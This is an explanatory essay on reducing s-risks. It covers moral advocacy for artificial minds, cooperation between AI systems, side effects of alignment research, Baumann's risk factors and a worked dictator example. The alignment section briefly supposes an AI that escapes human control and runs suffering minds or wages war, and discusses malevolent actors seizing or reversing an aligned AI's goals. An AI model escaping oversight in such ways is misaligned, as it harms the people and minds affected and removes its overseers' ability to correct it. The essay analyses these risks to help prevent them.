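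People who care about a new kind of being may want more of them to exist. Suppose a civilisation that doesn't care about artificial minds builds a million of them as tools, and 20 percent, or 200,000, are miserable. A civilisation that values artificial lives might create a billion and look after them so well that only 0.1 percent, or a million, are miserable. The second civilisation would have five times as many miserable minds, even though each of its minds is 200 times less likely to be miserable.

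The effect of a campaign depends on what it asks people to value. It can encourage them to want minds not to suffer without encouraging them to want more minds to exist. DiGiovanni suggests promoting norms against actions that risk immense suffering. A civilisation with such a norm would hesitate to create a billion minds before it could protect almost all of them.

Moral concern can also give threateners leverage over the people who feel it, but threateners might come to care too. Evans was indifferent to the town's hunger, so his threat was worth making whenever it had more than a 20 percent chance of success. If he minded the hunger at 10, a failed threat would cost him 11 instead of 1, and the threat would be worth

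4*p* − 11(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 11

to him. He would then need a chance of success above 73 percent. Concern that spread to everyone might therefore reduce threats. The danger is that it will spread mainly among people who would never make them, while the Evanses of the world stay as they are. Advocates can prepare for this by supporting work on surrogate goals and other ways of making threats less harmful.

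Campaigns can also provoke opposition. In DiGiovanni's example, one group lobbies governments against space exploration to prevent incidental s-risks, and another lobbies for it because its members want a great civilisation among the stars. If their efforts cancel out, both groups have wasted their money. They might do better to agree on settling space with strong protections for anyone who could suffer there. DiGiovanni also recommends making arguments about suffering that open-minded people would welcome even if they ended up disagreeing.

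Advocates may also make people care about suffering in a reckless way. Someone who tries to reduce suffering as much as possible but poorly understands the consequences may do a lot of damage. DiGiovanni therefore wants advocates to promote caution along with concern.

### Cooperation between AI systems

DiGiovanni considers research on cooperation between AI systems a more robust way to reduce s-risks than general work on making AI do what people want. This research includes surrogate goals and ways to help systems agree when they have different but reasonable ideas of fairness. For example, one system might favor splitting a resource equally between two parties, while another favors splitting it in proportion to their contributions. If their makers trained them separately without considering this difference, both might refuse to give way.

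Researchers also study how systems could reveal private information that would otherwise lead them to risk a fight. Companies can coordinate during development so that their systems don't end up with incompatible ways of bargaining. Coordination would also reduce the pressure to skip safety measures to finish first.

This kind of work is well suited to preventing executed threats, since neither side wants threats carried out. But a bargain protects only those whose interests the bargainers represent. Two companies that each run a trillion miserable workers could settle all their disputes and leave the workers just as miserable.

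Peace may even protect a cruel ruler. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, Baumann argues that strong defences may be a bigger concern for s-risks than strong weapons, because other powers cannot deter a ruler they are unable to attack. If rival powers were galaxies apart, each could be safe from invasion and free to torture its own subjects. The essay on fanaticism gives North Korea as a small example. Its nuclear weapons help keep the peace, but they also make other countries unwilling to stop its human rights abuses.

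Powers that cooperate can also make rules about what each does at home. Baumann thinks that enforcing even a few basic rules, such as a ban on deliberately harming others or threatening to do so, would plausibly prevent the worst outcomes. But such rules are hard to enforce against a power with impregnable defences. It would be safer to agree on the rules, and on how to check compliance, before any power has such defences.

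### Side effects of AI alignment

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An AI that escaped human control might run vast numbers of suffering minds to help it plan, or go to war with other systems. DiGiovanni accepts that alignment would reduce these dangers, but doubts that more work on it reliably reduces s-risks.

One reason for doubt is the near miss, in which an AI learns to care about suffering but gets its goal slightly wrong. MichaelStJules (2021) asked how researchers weigh this risk in *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks …?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In reply, steve2152 compared alignment to throwing darts. The bullseye is a future that people want. Some areas around it are terrible, because they contain beings like us in torment. Missing the board means an AI that wants something random, such as paperclips,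 and probably creates neither happiness nor suffering.

The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate how better aim could first increase the danger and then reduce it.

| Skill at alignment | Misses the board | Hits a terrible area | Hits the bullseye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Excellent | 1% | 1% | 98% |

If developers would have poor aim without special effort, a little alignment research could make torment ten times as likely. But steve2152 thinks they would come close to what they intended anyway, because everyone who builds an AI wants it to do roughly what they ask, and the obvious methods are good enough for that. If so, further research would move them from the second row towards the third.

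MichaelStJules doubted that bringing an AI closer to human values reliably reduces the risk, because each step might make the AI more interested in creating sentient beings and might give other agents more to threaten. Steve2152 answered that not all safety research involves teaching an AI everything that people value. It also includes limiting AI systems to narrow tasks and checking what would happen if a programmer got a sign wrong. MichaelStJules replied that these kinds of research are hard to separate in practice, because research on teaching AI human values may later help people to attempt the riskier version.

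The way today's AI systems learn gives some support to steve2152's assumption about the starting point. Language models absorb trillions of words of human writing before anyone tries to shape their goals, so they already have detailed information about suffering. It would be hard to build such a system without some risk of a near miss. That makes work on preventing near misses valuable, but it doesn't settle whether every other kind of alignment work helps.

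The other main worry is that alignment might succeed but serve a cruel person. *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe* (Buhler, 2023) lists ways this could happen. Someone who wants to cause harm might lead an AI company, steal a rival's technology or take control of an AI that others built. They might also deliberately reverse the goals of a benevolent AI, which would work only if the AI already cared about welfare on a large scale.

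*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that sadistic and fanatical preferences might survive learning and reflection. The usual proposal, to have AI follow what its user would want after that process, might therefore fail to prevent cruelty. Developers could instead train AI on fixed principles that forbid cruelty, whoever gives the orders. That would help against someone who takes over the AI later, unless he could retrain it or had chosen the principles himself.

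Alignment research therefore needs to be combined with other measures, especially good security and limits on who can control the most powerful systems. An aligned AI controlled by people like Grant would probably prevent a great deal of suffering caused by carelessness. But an aligned AI controlled by someone like Cole might be worse than one that had escaped his control and pursued only paperclips.

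### Baumann's risk factors

All these remedies can also affect risks other than the one they target. Baumann has also proposed an approach that doesn't start from a particular cause. He lists four risk factors, which are conditions that make many different s-risks more likely or more severe, much as high blood pressure can lead to a stroke or a heart attack.

- **Advanced technology.** Humanity can't cause astronomical suffering without the means to do it, such as space settlement or detailed simulations of minds.
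- **Too little effort to prevent s-risks.** People may not foresee them, may fear losing a race if they take precautions, or may not care.
- **Weak security and law enforcement.** A society may be unable to stop people or AI systems that want to cause harm.
- **Polarisation and very different values.** Hostile groups find it harder to compromise and easier to start conflicts, and some may want to hurt each other.

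Baumann thinks that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other respects can make up for a single weakness. For example, suppose each factor triples the expected suffering. One factor multiplies it by 3, but four multiply it by

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

Removing any one of the four factors would then cut the total by two thirds, from 81 to 27, so it would make sense to work on whichever is easiest to change.

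A great advantage of reducing polarisation is that it applies even to s-risks nobody has imagined, which may be most of them. People can also work on it without agreeing on whether a future atrocity would come from hatred or indifference. Compromise would give some protection against both, by calming conflicts and by giving a minority who care about artificial minds a chance to win protections that require little sacrifice from others.

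The two approaches overlap. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* suggests treating malevolence as a risk factor, since malevolent leaders can also undermine institutions, start wars and spread extremism. On this view, keeping a sadist out of office is worthwhile even if he would never have been able to torture anyone.

Choosing interventions by risk factor still requires some attention to intent. Baumann includes indifference among his factors, but adds in a footnote that this applies to incidental and natural s-risks, and that more compassion might increase agential ones. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for artificial minds would therefore need to consider how it affects each kind of risk. The same is true of security, because a defence that keeps bad actors out can also protect one who is already inside.

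### When the two approaches disagree

The risk-factor approach is most useful early on, when nobody knows which s-risk is coming. A donor today can't know whether some future ruler will be a sadist or a slave owner, but can support institutions that would restrain both. A donor who was confident that agential s-risks are far worse might instead fund research on detecting malevolence, which does little about indifference, while one who was confident that incidental s-risks are far worse might fund painless technology, which can't stop a sadist. With so little evidence about likelihood and severity, there is a good case for spending much of the money on conditions that affect both kinds of risk.

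The cause of suffering becomes more important once a particular danger has been identified. Suppose a company is about to open a huge simulation in which the characters suffer. General advice to reduce polarisation would do little by then. Regulators need to know whether the company would accept characters that feel nothing, which is the question they would ask when applying the removal test.

Many real dangers would have several causes. DiGiovanni worries about civilisations that force digital minds to work and about dictators who punish rule-breakers out of all proportion, and one regime could do both. The fanaticism essay suggests that fanatics might gain an economic advantage by exploiting digital minds without moral restraint.

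Suppose a dictator called Lowe has a billion digital workers. They are exhausted, and his overseers use pain to speed up the slow ones. He also keeps copies of former rebels in endless torment because he thinks they deserve it. Simpler programs running in the background also suffer, though nobody suspects they can. The table gives the amount of suffering from each source in arbitrary units. Reformers could offer Lowe painless workers who are equally productive, or they could replace him with Moss, who wants the work done and doesn't care how.

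| Source of suffering | Now | Painless workers under Lowe | Existing workers under Moss | Painless workers under Moss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion (tolerated side effect) | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Pain to speed up work (means) | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Torment of rebels (end) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Background programs (unknown side effect) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 85 | 5 |

Someone who called the whole regime agential because its ruler is cruel might put all their effort into removing him, which would prevent only 15 percent of the suffering. Using painless workers would prevent 80 percent, though it would leave him in power. But if the rebels' torment came to 500 units instead of 15, using painless workers would leave 505 units of suffering, while removing the ruler would leave only 85. Reformers therefore need to know how much suffering each cause produces as well as what the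 causes are.

Neither ruler would care about the results of research on the background programs, so the research would be useful only if someone like Hill took over.

Lowe might also refuse a design that couldn't feel pain if he wanted to be able to punish future rebels. He would be more likely to accept painless workers for ordinary jobs, where they would save him the cost of overseers, and keep minds that can feel pain for punishment. He might then spend the savings on tormenting more rebels. Even if that doubled the rebels' suffering to 30, total suffering would be 35, far less than before.

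Good institutions and secure AI might have kept Lowe from taking power at all, and both could have been recommended without a table. Once he has strong defences, his neighbours may be unable to remove him or free the rebels, but they could still give him the design for workers that feel no pain.
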